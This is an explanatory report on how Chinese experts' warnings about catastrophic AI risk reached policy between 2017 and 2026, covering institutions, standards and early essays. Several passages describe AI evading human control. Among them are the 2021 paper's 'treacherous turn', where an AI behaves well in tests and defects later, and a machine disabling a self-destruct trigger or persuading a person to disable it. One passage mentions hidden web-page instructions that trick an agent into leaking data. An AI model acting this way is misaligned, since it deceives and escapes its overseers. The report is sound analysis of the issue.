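# Chinese expert concern about catastrophic AI risk and how it reached policy, from the late 2010s to 2026

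## Terms, institutions and how to tell whether an idea reached policy

Since about 2017, some of China's leading computer scientists, philosophers and policy advisers have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or help people cause harm on a vast scale. Over the same period, the Chinese government made AI a national priority and wrote some of the world's first binding rules for it. Phrases close to these warnings now appear in documents from the ruling Communist Party, the internet regulator and the standards bodies.

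Observers disagree about how seriously to take those phrases. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, saw mounting evidence in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that China shares the worry about extreme risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese official language, counters that "AI safety" in official Chinese usage puts the regime's political security first. Judging between them requires knowing what the words mean and which Chinese bodies can impose binding requirements.

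### Catastrophic risk, misuse and loss of control

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of mass death or of a permanent loss of human control. "Existential" is a stronger term for harm that would threaten humanity's survival. AI could lead to catastrophe in two ways. One is misuse, which is harm that people do with the help of AI, above all through cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The other is loss of control, which means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by experts from many countries, divides the risks in much the same way. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the report puts cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and effects on the labour market in a separate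 class of systemic risks. Job losses can do great damage without being catastrophic in the sense used here.

Most of the Chinese warnings concern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks. Older Chinese texts usually refer to AGI as "strong AI".

Official texts do not always follow these distinctions. In September 2025 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes the framework's warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The drafters feared that terrorists might obtain such knowledge through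 an AI system, which is a misuse risk. They dealt with human control over AI systems in other passages. Counting the phrase "loss of control" in Chinese documents will therefore overstate how often they discuss humans losing control of AI.

### One word for safety and security

A bigger source of confusion is the word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context does not make clear which is meant. Three official uses show how widely the meanings differ.

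The word *anquan* in the title of TC260's framework covers the safety of AI models as the term is understood abroad. An appendix contains the principle that humans should "retain the final decision-making authority", and the suggested measures include circuit breakers for extreme situations.

In February 2026 a vulnerability database under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued an ordinary cybersecurity warning about "relatively high security risks" in some versions of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user). The national computer emergency team warned in March about malicious plugins and about hidden instructions on web pages that trick the agent into leaking data, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

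A March 2025 standard for generative AI lists 31 "main safety and security risks" (主要安全风险). Colville found that violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list. Developers have to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. One set of sample questions, which a body involved in drafting the standard helped to write, treats Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. Here *anquan* mostly means political content control, although some of the 31 risks match international standards.

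A single sentence can also combine the meanings. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the regulator's website that version 2.0 of the framework was meant to guard national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, as China Daily reported. The political sense is not fading as the others grow. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that political requirements have moved further into China's technical standards for generative AI. Sheehan and Colville can therefore both be right about the word. Readers can tell which meanings apply in a given document by looking at what it requires developers to test or change.

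### Who can issue what

Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, divides China's AI rules into framework legislation, administrative measures and technical standards, all of which have more official standing than an expert's idea has at first.

An idea usually begins in a university or a state-backed laboratory. The computer scientist Andrew Yao and the technology-policy scholar Xue Lan work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, directed by Zhou Bowen, publishes much technical safety research, and the philosopher and AI scientist Zeng Yi has led the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance since its founding in February 2025. People in such places can publish papers and test results, propose frameworks and sign statements, but none of these are binding. As Sheehan observes, however, Chinese academics tend to fill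 the government's advisory bodies, while company executives are less eager or able to shape the public debate. This gives the academics a route to policy that their American colleagues often lack.

The most important advisory body in the early history is the expert committee on AI governance attached to the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), chaired by Xue Lan. It issued eight governance principles in 2019 and a set of ethical norms in 2021. Both are soft law, meaning official principles, norms or voluntary standards that carry no penalty.

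The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, employs both engineers and policy analysts, some of whom have worked closely with the internet regulator. It also invites companies to register for tests it runs, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of that year covered only part of the new list. A company that does badly faces at most some embarrassment, and perhaps none, because CAICT has usually published its results without naming companies.

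TC260 writes many of the national standards for AI under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. Many of these standards are voluntary on paper, but in practice a voluntary text can determine what a company must show before launch. CAC regulations require providers of generative AI to register their services and assess their own *anquan*. Kwan Yee Ng explained in *AI Policy in China* (2024) that these self-assessments largely followed a technical document TC260 had issued in February 2024. The document also advised providers to watch for long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but it had no concrete tests for them. The first draft of the national standard that grew out of it, in May 2024, did not specify these risks at all.

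The CAC can turn an idea into a binding duty. It led the regulations on recommendation algorithms (2021), "deep synthesis" (synthetic images, voices and text, 2022) and generative AI (2023). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes the CAC's filing system as the main clearance for generative AI services. The CAC answers to a Party commission on cyberspace, and its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, which helps to explain why the CAC gives priority to content.

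The State Council, roughly China's cabinet, sits above the ministries. It issues national plans and can prepare draft laws for the legislature, the National People's Congress. In July 2017 it published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and is still the standard reference for China's national AI goals. The plan is mainly about promoting the industry, but it also includes a timetable for building up AI regulation over the same period.

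The top institutions are the Politburo, which leads the Party, and the wider Central Committee. The Politburo occasionally holds a study session where an outside expert lectures the leaders on one subject, which is the most direct way for an idea to reach them. A decision of a Central Committee plenum sets out what every ministry should work on but places no direct duty on companies. Ng counts such decisions among the most authoritative signs of what the leaders think.

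The order above is convenient, but few ideas move through it one step at a time. Asia Society's analysts say that the laboratories and think tanks that can test a frontier model lack the power to stop its release, and that no single body with that power specialises in judging frontier risks.

### Sheehan's account of how the rules get made

The most useful general model of the process comes from Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). He split finished regulations into terms, concepts and requirements, then looked for the earliest appearance of each in state media, scholarship and company papers.

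From this he drew a "policy funnel" of four layers. Real-world events, such as the success of ChatGPT, create a problem. The Party's ideology and the priorities of its leader, Xi Jinping, determine how officials understand the problem and which answers are unacceptable. In the "world of ideas", scholars, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue over solutions. Competing bureaucracies then turn some of these solutions into rules. Proposals move back and forth between the layers, and for AI, Sheehan found most of the activity in the last two. Xi set broad aims, such as that AI be "safe, reliable and controllable", and apparently left the details to others.

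The tracing showed that the term "algorithmic recommendation" went back to a 2017 Party campaign against ByteDance's news apps, whose automated feeds weakened the Party's control over the news agenda. Protections for delivery workers entered the regulation on recommendation algorithms after academics and journalists documented how algorithms drove the workers' schedules. The technology company Tencent promoted the phrase "deep synthesis" because "deepfakes" had become politically toxic, and the phrase was later used in the title of the regulation on such content.

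So outsiders can shape binding Chinese rules, but it is less certain how far this applies to catastrophic risk. Sheehan's cases all concern online services whose harms officials could already see, and in each the CAC wanted to act anyway. Experts who warn about future systems cannot point to people already being harmed, such as delivery workers. Sheehan's forecast of a draft AI law in late 2023 or 2024 was also wrong, and in spring 2026 it was still unclear whether there would be such a law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is more sceptical, reporting that academics continue to debate AI governance intensely with little visible effect on what the government does.

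### Four kinds of evidence

"Uptake" means that an expert idea appears in an official text, an institution or a binding duty. Four kinds of evidence help show whether uptake happened and whether the experts contributed to it: shared wording, shared people, timing, and a resulting duty or budget.

Shared wording is the kind of evidence that is easiest to find and to overrate. In a hypothetical case, a professor publishes an essay in March on machines that might resist being switched off, and asks that every large model have an "emergency brake". In September a ministry issues a guideline with the clause "AI systems should have an emergency brake". The drafters may have read the essay. But they and the professor may both have taken the phrase from a foreign report published the previous winter, or the professor may have taken it from a vice-minister's speech, since scholars who want officials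 to listen have good reason to use official vocabulary. The drafters may also have meant something else, such as a way for a platform to take a chatbot offline when it starts to discuss a banned subject. An earlier draft without the clause, or the professor's name on the list of drafters, would help to decide between these explanations. If no company has to install the brake, even a proven borrowing affected only the wording of the guideline.

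Common wording can mislead analysts. One issue of AI Safety in China interpreted an essay on national security as suggesting concern about loss of control because its author had repeated a well-known slogan about controllable technology. Unusual wording is better evidence of where an idea came from. Sheehan could trace "deep synthesis" back to Tencent because the term was hardly used outside China, whereas "human control" is too widely used to trace in this way.

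Overlap in the people involved is better evidence, because it shows that a channel exists. Since March 2026 Zhou Bowen has chaired TC260's new working group on AI safety while running the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zeng Yi is a co-lead of the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include CAICT, several universities and companies such as Alibaba Cloud. However, overlap does not show who persuaded whom, and the same people may convey quite different ideas. Colville points out that ten of the seventeen companies behind a Chinese AI safety pledge of December 2024 also contributed to the standard with the 31 risks, as did two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety.

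An essay cannot have shaped a text that came before it, but even when the essay came first, some other event may explain the text. The CAC and its partners completed the deep synthesis rules five days before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and ChatGPT explains why the CAC had a new draft on generative AI by April 2023. Diplomacy can also be the cause. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI at a British summit in 2023, and Sheehan noted that Chinese officials, who feared exclusion from international rule-making, had reason to sign whether or not they shared the concern.

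The hardest evidence to find is a resulting duty or budget, meaning that somebody must now do or pay for something because of the risk. The political content rules easily meet this test because they come with question banks and compulsory filing. Their effect is visible in the products. When Colville asked chatbots from Zhipu and DeepSeek for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, both gave stock replies about government policy and named no programmes. For catastrophic risk, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found only non-binding documents, and cited a survey in which three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from 2026, shows a similar contrast. The ban is a rule, while the material on agents, which includes ways for people to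 intervene in a running system, comes from a research report that proposes future standards.

This last test can be too strict if applied too early, because non-binding texts in China may quickly become binding. TC260 had a draft plan of standards ready four months after the first version of its framework, and ten days after version 2.0 it was recruiting organisations to write a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding tools much faster than the United States would. The absence of a duty in a given year shows that uptake is incomplete, but it is weak evidence about whether a duty will exist the following year.

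Much of what outsiders know about this subject comes from Concordia AI, which describes itself as a social enterprise for AI safety and governance. It publishes an annual survey of the field and the *AI Safety in China* newsletter. It also takes part in the field it covers. It wrote a risk-management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rates frontier models on its own monitoring platform, hosts a safety forum at the yearly World AI Conference in Shanghai and helps arrange unofficial talks between Chinese and foreign experts. Ng, who works there, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Readers can check Concordia AI's reports of who published what, and when, against the originals, but its opinions on how much a document matters deserve more caution because it is trying to persuade Chinese policymakers to take these risks seriously.

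## First warnings and their reception, 2017–2019

Chinese readers began arguing about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human being, about a year before machine victories at the board game Go made AI a national topic. In February 2015, a translation of a long American blog post about superintelligence spread on the messaging app WeChat. The blogger compared the creation of such a machine to the arrival of an all-powerful god on Earth and wondered whether the god would be kind. In *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory"), William Wang (王, 2015), then at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that the post's hand-drawn charts had no real data behind them and asked whether it was science or junk.

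*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a 2015 article on a "superbrain" by Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University. Huang saw no fundamental barrier to a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain. He expected one partly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that succeeds it. He was fairly optimistic and hoped a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people, though he admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

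AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie, by three games to none, in May 2017. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned about AI that year in a video address to the Global Mobile Internet Conference in Beijing. According to ZDNet's *Stephen Hawking issues familiar warning to China against AI*, he began from the premise that a computer can in principle do whatever a biological brain can do. Because evolution improves people only slowly, he argued, they "couldn't compete and could be superseded by AI". He had also said AI could be the best thing ever to happen to humanity, and he wanted serious oversight of it.

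The venture capitalist Lee Kai-fu, who once ran Google's business in China, doubted that anyone could derive such outcomes from the science of the day. His objection is stronger against the forecast than against the possibility. Lee had a point, since Hawking gave no date and described no route from existing programs to the machine he feared, but a lack of evidence about when something will happen does not make it safe. Hawking also explained how machines might become more capable than people, but not why they would use that advantage against humans.

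### The argument from consciousness

Chinese sceptics most readily replied that machines are not conscious. A June 2016 essay, 人民论坛网's *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How 'Strong AI' Will Change the World"), classed AlphaGo as "weak AI", a tool with no intentions or inner experience. According to the essay, a machine could, under existing conditions, get out of control only in the way an aircraft, a dam or a nuclear plant can. It argued that the danger worth worrying about was that a few people would use the technology to curtail the freedom and dignity of the rest.

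The same reply came up in July 2017 at a round table that the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao printed as *人工智能：边原创冲刺边伦理“刹车”* (roughly, "AI: Sprint for Originality, Brake with Ethics") (文汇报, 2017). Two humanities scholars debated two scientists. Wei Hui, one of the scientists, thought that people had badly underestimated the complexity of human intelligence, as anyone who tries to simulate it finds out. An audience member asked about the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had told a Beijing audience that month that inorganic beings would gradually replace organic ones. In the exchange, which the newspaper printed the next day (文汇报, 2017), the humanities scholar Yu Hai answered that Harari's prediction assumes conscious machines, and that Harari had granted that no existing machine is conscious. Yu could not say whether engineers would ever be able to give a machine a "heart", but he trusted that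 future people would refuse to, because their survival would depend on refusing.

In May 2018, a speaker in the science lecture series SELF格致论道 said that science had no known path to machine consciousness. He therefore compared some of the fears about AI at the time to those of the man of Qi, who worries in a Chinese proverb that the sky will fall.

This is a weak reply to the concern about loss of control, because a program that pursues a badly chosen goal can do harm and be hard to stop whether or not it is conscious. Yu's fallback position is also weak, since it depends on every future developer showing restraint. But the argument about consciousness had a lasting effect on the debate, because it let both sides treat whether machines will become conscious as the question to settle. Brian Tse, who spoke about Chinese attitudes at an international conference on AGI in January 2019, included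 "competence vs consciousness" in his list of challenges for international discussion. *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI* (Tse, 2019), the slides from his talk, is also a useful record of who in China was already worried.

Some philosophers accepted the danger but were still optimistic. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), Han Shuifa (韩, 2019) of Peking University wrote that superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even exterminate people, but he hoped that people would improve too. He argued that people raise their own intellectual powers by building better machines and that they would have to direct their own evolution from now on, but he did not show that they would improve as fast as the machines.

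### Zhao Tingyang's three conditions

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, set out his concern about catastrophic AI risk in a long essay in 2018. Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, devoted an issue of his newsletter to the essay. *The Bostrom of China?*, as the issue was titled, compared Zhao with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher best known for writing on superintelligence.

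Zhao separated near-term worries about AI from distant ones, and described four that were near-term. One was a paradox about self-driving cars, which he distinguished from the trolley problem of choosing whom a runaway vehicle should hit. Another was unemployment, where he argued that Marx had failed to predict high technology. He also feared that AI would estrange people from one another, and he worried about AI weapons, the only one of the four that could plausibly cause mass death.

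Zhao's more distant worry was superintelligence, which he considered an existential risk. As Tse quoted him, he accepted that it might still be some time away, but thought people had reason to prepare because the result could be "the irreversible end of humanity". This precautionary argument assumes that superintelligence is possible and that its worst outcome would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. It does not depend on a forecast, so Lee Kai-fu's objection to Hawking has little force against it. It also does not show how likely the worst outcome is, or how much present benefit people should give up to avoid it.

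Zhao went further than most of his contemporaries by asking what would have to be true for superintelligence to be safe. Ding reported three conditions.

People would first need a practically boundless supply of energy, for example from extremely efficient solar power, so that they and the machines would have no reason to fight over resources. This assumes that conflict comes from scarcity. But a machine might also need land, metals or computer chips, and it might come into conflict with people for reasons unrelated to resources, such as their attempts to switch it off.

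Zhao also wanted engineers to build in a kind of self-destruct bomb that would go off if an AI system tried to modify its own programming. He had identified a real problem, since a program that can rewrite itself can delete its own restrictions. But a system capable of that may also be able to disable the bomb's trigger, get a person to disable it, or have a copy without the bomb built elsewhere. Systems that learn also change constantly in ordinary use, so somebody would have to define which changes should set the bomb off.

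Zhao's last condition was political. He held that technical safeguards would not be enough without a new kind of world politics, and he proposed his own theory of *tianxia* ("all-under-heaven"), in which the whole world forms a single political order. This would address the problem that when only some countries adopt a safeguard, the others have a reason to go without it. But states have never come close to such an order, and Zhao's precaution is useful only if the order exists before the machine does. A more modest agreement between the leading AI powers might achieve much of the same effect, and later Chinese and foreign scientists asked for roughly that.

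Zhao returned to the subject in a 2022 book, which Xuejian Zhou reviewed in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*.

### Zhou Zhihua's advice to researchers

In a 2018 article, the machine-learning scientist Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University wrote that humanity would probably face its greatest survival crisis the day strong AI emerged, according to the English quotation on Tse's slides. He argued that serious researchers who really believed they would succeed "should not touch strong AI".

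It was striking for a leading figure in machine learning to publish this one year after the State Council had set the goal of leading the world in AI. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that Chinese intellectuals have considerable room to comment on their own fields until the leadership settles on a clear view. In 2018 the leadership had a clear view on developing AI but hardly any on AGI.

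The argument is that researchers should not work on strong AI, whether or not they expect to succeed. A researcher who expects to succeed also expects to bring on the crisis, and the work is hardly a serious project for one who does not expect to succeed.

In the quoted passage, Zhou offers no support for his main premise, that success in building strong AI would probably endanger human survival. He does not mention there what the machine would do or why people could not stop it. His advice also relies on the conscience of individual scientists. If only the cautious ones follow it, strong AI may arrive at about the same time in the hands of less careful people. It is also unclear which research counts as touching strong AI, since a general system could grow out of many narrow projects whose researchers never intended to build one.

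Companies were meanwhile moving toward AGI. Tse's slides quote Yao Xing, a vice-president of the technology company Tencent, as saying that building AGI was one of the three strategic directions of its AI laboratory. Zhou Bowen, then head of AI research at the retailer JD.com and later director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, saw no timetable for AGI but named seven technical challenges that stood between narrow AI and AGI. Tencent acknowledged the risk in its AI principles, which included a precautionary clause to ensure that any AGI or superintelligence "that may appear in the future serves the interests of humanity". The clause did not specify what the company would do differently to achieve this.

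### What the legislators heard

In autumn 2018 two scientists gave lectures on AI to China's leaders. One of them, Tan Tieniu, was a computer vision specialist and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He spoke to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most laws between the full legislature's yearly sessions. The English translation of his lecture, Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, shows in detail how an establishment scientist presented extreme risk to lawmakers.

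Near the start of his lecture to the legislators, Tan said that opinion was split between an "angel camp" and a "devil camp". The devil camp thought AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons and could set off a third world war. He then cited the warnings about digital, physical and political security in a report on the malicious use of AI, which Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions had published that February.

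Tan presented loss of control to them mainly as a mistaken idea. He listed popular misconceptions about AI, including the belief that "within 30 years, robots will rule the world" and enslave people. He said such ideas would harm the development of AI. General AI, he said, was "still in its starting phase", and existing systems had intelligence without wisdom and "IQ, but not EQ". He asked for efforts to rid the public of its "misunderstanding of and panic towards AI".

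Tan was right about the systems of 2018, but he addressed the least defensible form of the worry and listed it alongside the claim that AI had already reached the level of a five-year-old. Tse reported a survey of AI experts in which the Chinese respondents' median estimate was that machines would exceed human performance in 28 years. Someone who believed that could reasonably want research on control to begin early, without expecting machines to enslave people. Tan himself called the move from specialised to general AI an "inevitable trend" and a goal for research, so he could hardly have thought the question was pointless.

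Most of the lecture concerned competition. Tan counted 1,325 high-quality American papers on frontier AI topics against 248 Chinese ones, and he warned of a bubble. Of his eight recommendations, laws came seventh and research on social effects came last. He said that to harvest the benefits of AI, "we must first ensure its secure, controllable, and reliable development". He pointed with approval to OpenAI and to the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 principles for beneficial AI that foreign researchers drew up in 2017 and Hawking signed. He recommended regulation as a help to the industry, saying that China was behind in law and risk management and that this could become a major constraint on innovation.

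### The Politburo session and "controllable"

Gao Wen, a computer scientist who was a dean at Peking University, lectured at the Politburo's study session on AI in October 2018. According to Sheehan, he was, as of 2024, the only scientist who had led a Politburo session on AI. The leadership does not normally publish these lectures, so it is hard to tell whether Gao raised extreme risks. *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (刘, 张 et al., 2021), which Gao co-wrote, discusses the dangers of strong AI, but it appeared more than two years after the lecture and does not show what he said there.

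Xi Jinping's instruction did become public. In the official account, he told officials to assess and prevent the potential risks of AI, to protect the people's interests and national security, and to ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable". Sheehan judges from the context that senior leaders who used this phrase were thinking more of national security and sovereign control over AI than of the technical safety of the systems, although an AI safety researcher could use the same words.

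Tan's lecture gives good reason to agree with him but does not quite settle the question, because Tan used "controllable" in two ways. In one passage he called for an "independent and controllable" innovation ecosystem, citing the American ban on sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which had shown the danger of relying on foreign chips. There the word plainly refers to China's control over its supply of technology. In the passage on law, he set "secure, controllable, and reliable" beside the Asilomar principles, where the more natural sense is that AI should do what people want. An official who heard both passages could have taken "controllable" in either sense or both.

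Later practice supports Sheehan's view. The CAC's first AI regulations, written in 2021 and 2022, required "safety/security evaluations" of algorithms, but he found that these were meant to stop politically sensitive content and violations of citizens' economic and social rights. The regulations did not require anyone to test whether a system would stay under human control.

Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, had already made "safe and controllable" the highest of his four AI principles, so the phrase did not come from philosophers.

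### Two sets of principles in 2019

Engineers and standards writers had begun to address AI risk in more technical documents. In 2018 CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, published a white paper on AI security. Its introduction, in DigiChina's *Translation: Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"*, mentions Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and Hawking and Elon Musk's part in the Asilomar principles. The paper then describes more immediate risks: unexplainable algorithms, dependence on data, and malicious use. A sentence that Tse quoted recommends international research both to make AI more robust and to promote its development "from narrow intelligence to general intelligence". CAICT's analysts evidently regarded general AI as the reward for solving safety problems, whereas Zhou Zhihua saw general AI itself as the safety problem.

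More than 30 academic and industry organisations contributed to another 2018 white paper, on AI standards, which included a section on safety, ethics and privacy (DigiChina, *Translation: Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'*, 2018). It called for regulation and assessment of AI systems that directly affect human safety and might threaten people, a category that could include both a superintelligence and a faulty self-driving car. A 2019 TC260 white paper came closer to the technical concern about catastrophic risk. It warned that unexpected emergent behaviour would make algorithms even harder to understand, and that autonomy could lead to algorithms improving themselves.

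Two Chinese bodies then issued general principles within a month of each other. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation founded in 2018, published the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019 together with leading universities, institutes and companies. The fifteen principles cover research, use and governance. The last, on long-term planning, encourages continuing research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. Another calls for cooperation to avoid a malicious AI race.

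The MOST expert committee followed in June with its eight principles. One is that AI should be safe and controllable, which the committee explained in terms of transparency, reliability, and the ability to audit and trace what a system does. The committee addressed future systems in the principle on "agile governance", where it called for continued research into the potential risks of "more advanced" AI and efforts to anticipate them, so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits society.

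| | Beijing AI Principles (May 2019) | MOST committee's principles (June 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | A research academy with universities, institutes and companies | An expert committee attached to a ministry |
| Future systems | Names AGI and superintelligence | Refers only to "more advanced" AI |
| What it asks for | Continuing research on their potential risks | Continuing research on, and anticipation of, their potential risks |
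| Penalty for ignoring it | None | None |

Both clauses call for continuing research into potential risks, with the aim of lasting benefit to society. The committee closer to the government used the vaguer term, "more advanced" AI, which could mean anything from slightly better image-recognition software to a machine that surpasses people at everything. A ministry could therefore endorse the clause without taking a position on whether AGI is possible.

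### How far the early warnings travelled

The likeness between these two clauses is the best evidence of uptake from the period. Zeng Yi led the drafting of the Beijing principles and was also a member of the MOST committee. He had been interested in such risks for some time, and Tse's slides quote him describing a student programme meant, among other things, to "prevent existential and potential risks". Given the distinctive wording, the gap of only a few weeks and Zeng's role in both texts, it is reasonable to think that the concern passed from the Beijing principles to the committee's text and lost its most specific terms, although proving this would require the committee's drafts.

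The case that Zhao and Zhou influenced the principles is much weaker. Their articles came out before both sets of principles, so the timing allows for it. But officials and their advisers openly cited the Asilomar principles, which are older than either article. The warnings Tan relayed to the legislators came from foreign institutions, and CAICT's analysts cited Hawking and Musk. Neither set of principles included Zhao's self-destruct device or Zhou's advice to leave strong AI alone. Official advice was the opposite of Zhou's, since both Tan and CAICT wanted China to advance towards general AI.

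Sheehan dates the appearance of frontier safety concerns in China's scientific elite to about 2020. Individuals had written about such concerns earlier, Huang in 2015 and Zhou in 2018, but the date seems about right for when prominent scientists and policy advisers began to share them and work on them together.

No duty or budget for extreme risk can be traced to any of these texts. Scholars' distance from the leadership does not readily explain this, since those who wanted to promote AI reached the leadership without much trouble. Before the 2017 plan, eighteen members of China's national academies sent a recommendation on AI development to the Central Committee and the State Council, and according to one signatory, the leaders valued and adopted it. The academies continued to give such advice. In February 2019, a task force under Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who later spoke often about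 AI risks, delivered the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Recommendations for the Development of the AI Industry in China* (2019).

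## The 2021 paper on strong AI and the rule of human control

The Chinese Academy of Engineering also commissioned an advisory project, begun under a 2019 project number, on the safety/security of AI and its "independent and controllable" development. Tan had used that phrase for China's control over its own technology. In 2021 the project produced a paper on how AGI could escape human control and what engineers might do about it.

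*针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (roughly, "Technical Strategies for Responding to the Safety/Security Risks of Strong AI") appeared in the academy's journal, *Strategic Study of CAE*. Its seven authors were Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi, Shi Boxin, Yu Zhaofei, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen. Gao, listed last, had lectured to the Politburo in 2018. The paper has no record of who wrote which part, so his name on it is weak evidence that he held every view in it. By 2024 he was describing AGI as a distant possibility.

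Wang Yanyu, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had already published a similar Chinese article in August 2020. He described forms that a strong-AI disaster might take and argued that ethical constraints and corporate self-regulation would largely fail to contain the growing risks.

Liu and colleagues also took a position on Zhou Zhihua's advice to leave strong AI alone. Huang had answered Zhou in the next issue of the same computing magazine, arguing that people could not be satisfied with weak AI and that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence. The 2021 paper cites both men, along with two scientists who thought AGI was still far off. It describes AGI research as both dangerous and promising, and concludes that researchers need safeguards and codes of conduct. Liu and colleagues complained that Chinese universities and companies concentrated on developing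 AI and paid little attention to AGI safety.

### From general intelligence to catastrophe

Liu and colleagues defined AGI as a single system that can handle every kind of task, whereas weak AI needs a new system for each kind. They did not think that better weak-AI algorithms alone would lead to AGI. They expected more detailed study of animal and human brains over the following 20 years to supply the design for a brain-like computer. Brain-like computing was Huang's research field.

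They expected such a machine to obey instructions at first and later tend to make its own decisions. Its designers would supply an initial agent, which people could control well enough, and rules for its further evolution. But the agent might learn to write its own rules, perhaps far more efficiently than people could, and each improvement would make it better at producing the next. This recursive self-improvement would take it far beyond human understanding.

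The 2021 paper uses an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec to identify the critical moment in AI development. Human abilities form a landscape in which the hardest tasks for a computer are the highest peaks, and a rising sea covers the tasks computers can already do. The critical moment comes when the water reaches the task of designing AI. Computers then take over the research, and nobody can guarantee that the algorithms they write are reliable.

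Whether an "intelligence explosion" follows depends on how much harder each redesign is than the last, which the paper does not discuss. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each one doubles the speed of the next. The second then takes six months, the third takes three, and any number of redesigns fits into two years. But if each redesign is also twice as hard as the one before, every redesign takes a year and progress stays steady. The paper gives no reason to expect the first pattern.

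They saw no cause for worry in a weak AI that people can control. But once an AI surpasses people in every respect and has consciousness, they argued, it becomes hard to judge whether it will keep following orders. They called this the "treacherous turn", a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They compared people to a principal and AGI to an agent acting on the principal's behalf. Because this agent can choose its strategy based on its own analysis, its good behaviour in early tests is weak evidence of how it will behave later.

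The paper concludes that if an intelligence explosion occurs, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic", in the translation Sheehan quotes. "Default" means the result if people do not do enough to prevent it.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. If nobody can tell whether a superior machine will obey, that is a good reason for precaution, but it does not make catastrophe inevitable. To fill this gap, Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Liu and colleagues left out both arguments and relied on consciousness, which Bostrom's case does not need. A reader who thought machines would never be conscious, as many Chinese sceptics did, could therefore dismiss the paper.

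### The proposed safeguards

The paper divides its measures between the research stage and the application stage, and adds two more in its conclusion.

| Measure | What it is meant to prevent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Make models explainable through brain science, meta-learning (learning how to learn) and mathematics | Hidden interference with what a system is doing | No accepted theory explains deep learning |
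| Write explicit rules for each separate action | Individual forbidden acts | A harmful plan can consist of permitted acts |
| Monitor behaviour with "trusted computing" and interrupt it from outside | Conduct that departs from human values | The monitor has to recognise bad conduct by a system that may be cleverer than its designers |
| Standardise models, training, data and safety guarantees | Unsafe or irreproducible design, training and operation | Much of the detail concerns speed and compatibility |
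| Detect deepfakes, put safety first in fields such as driving and medicine, and guard against malicious components | Misuse, design errors and hostile code | These are mostly problems of existing AI |
| Select the system's motives in advance | The treacherous turn | No method comes with a way to carry it out reliably |
| Give the system human values | Harm in situations that no rule foresaw | Nobody knows how to reproduce the way people acquire values |
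| Cooperate internationally and train more specialists | Being unprepared for emergencies | Shared research may also bring AGI closer |
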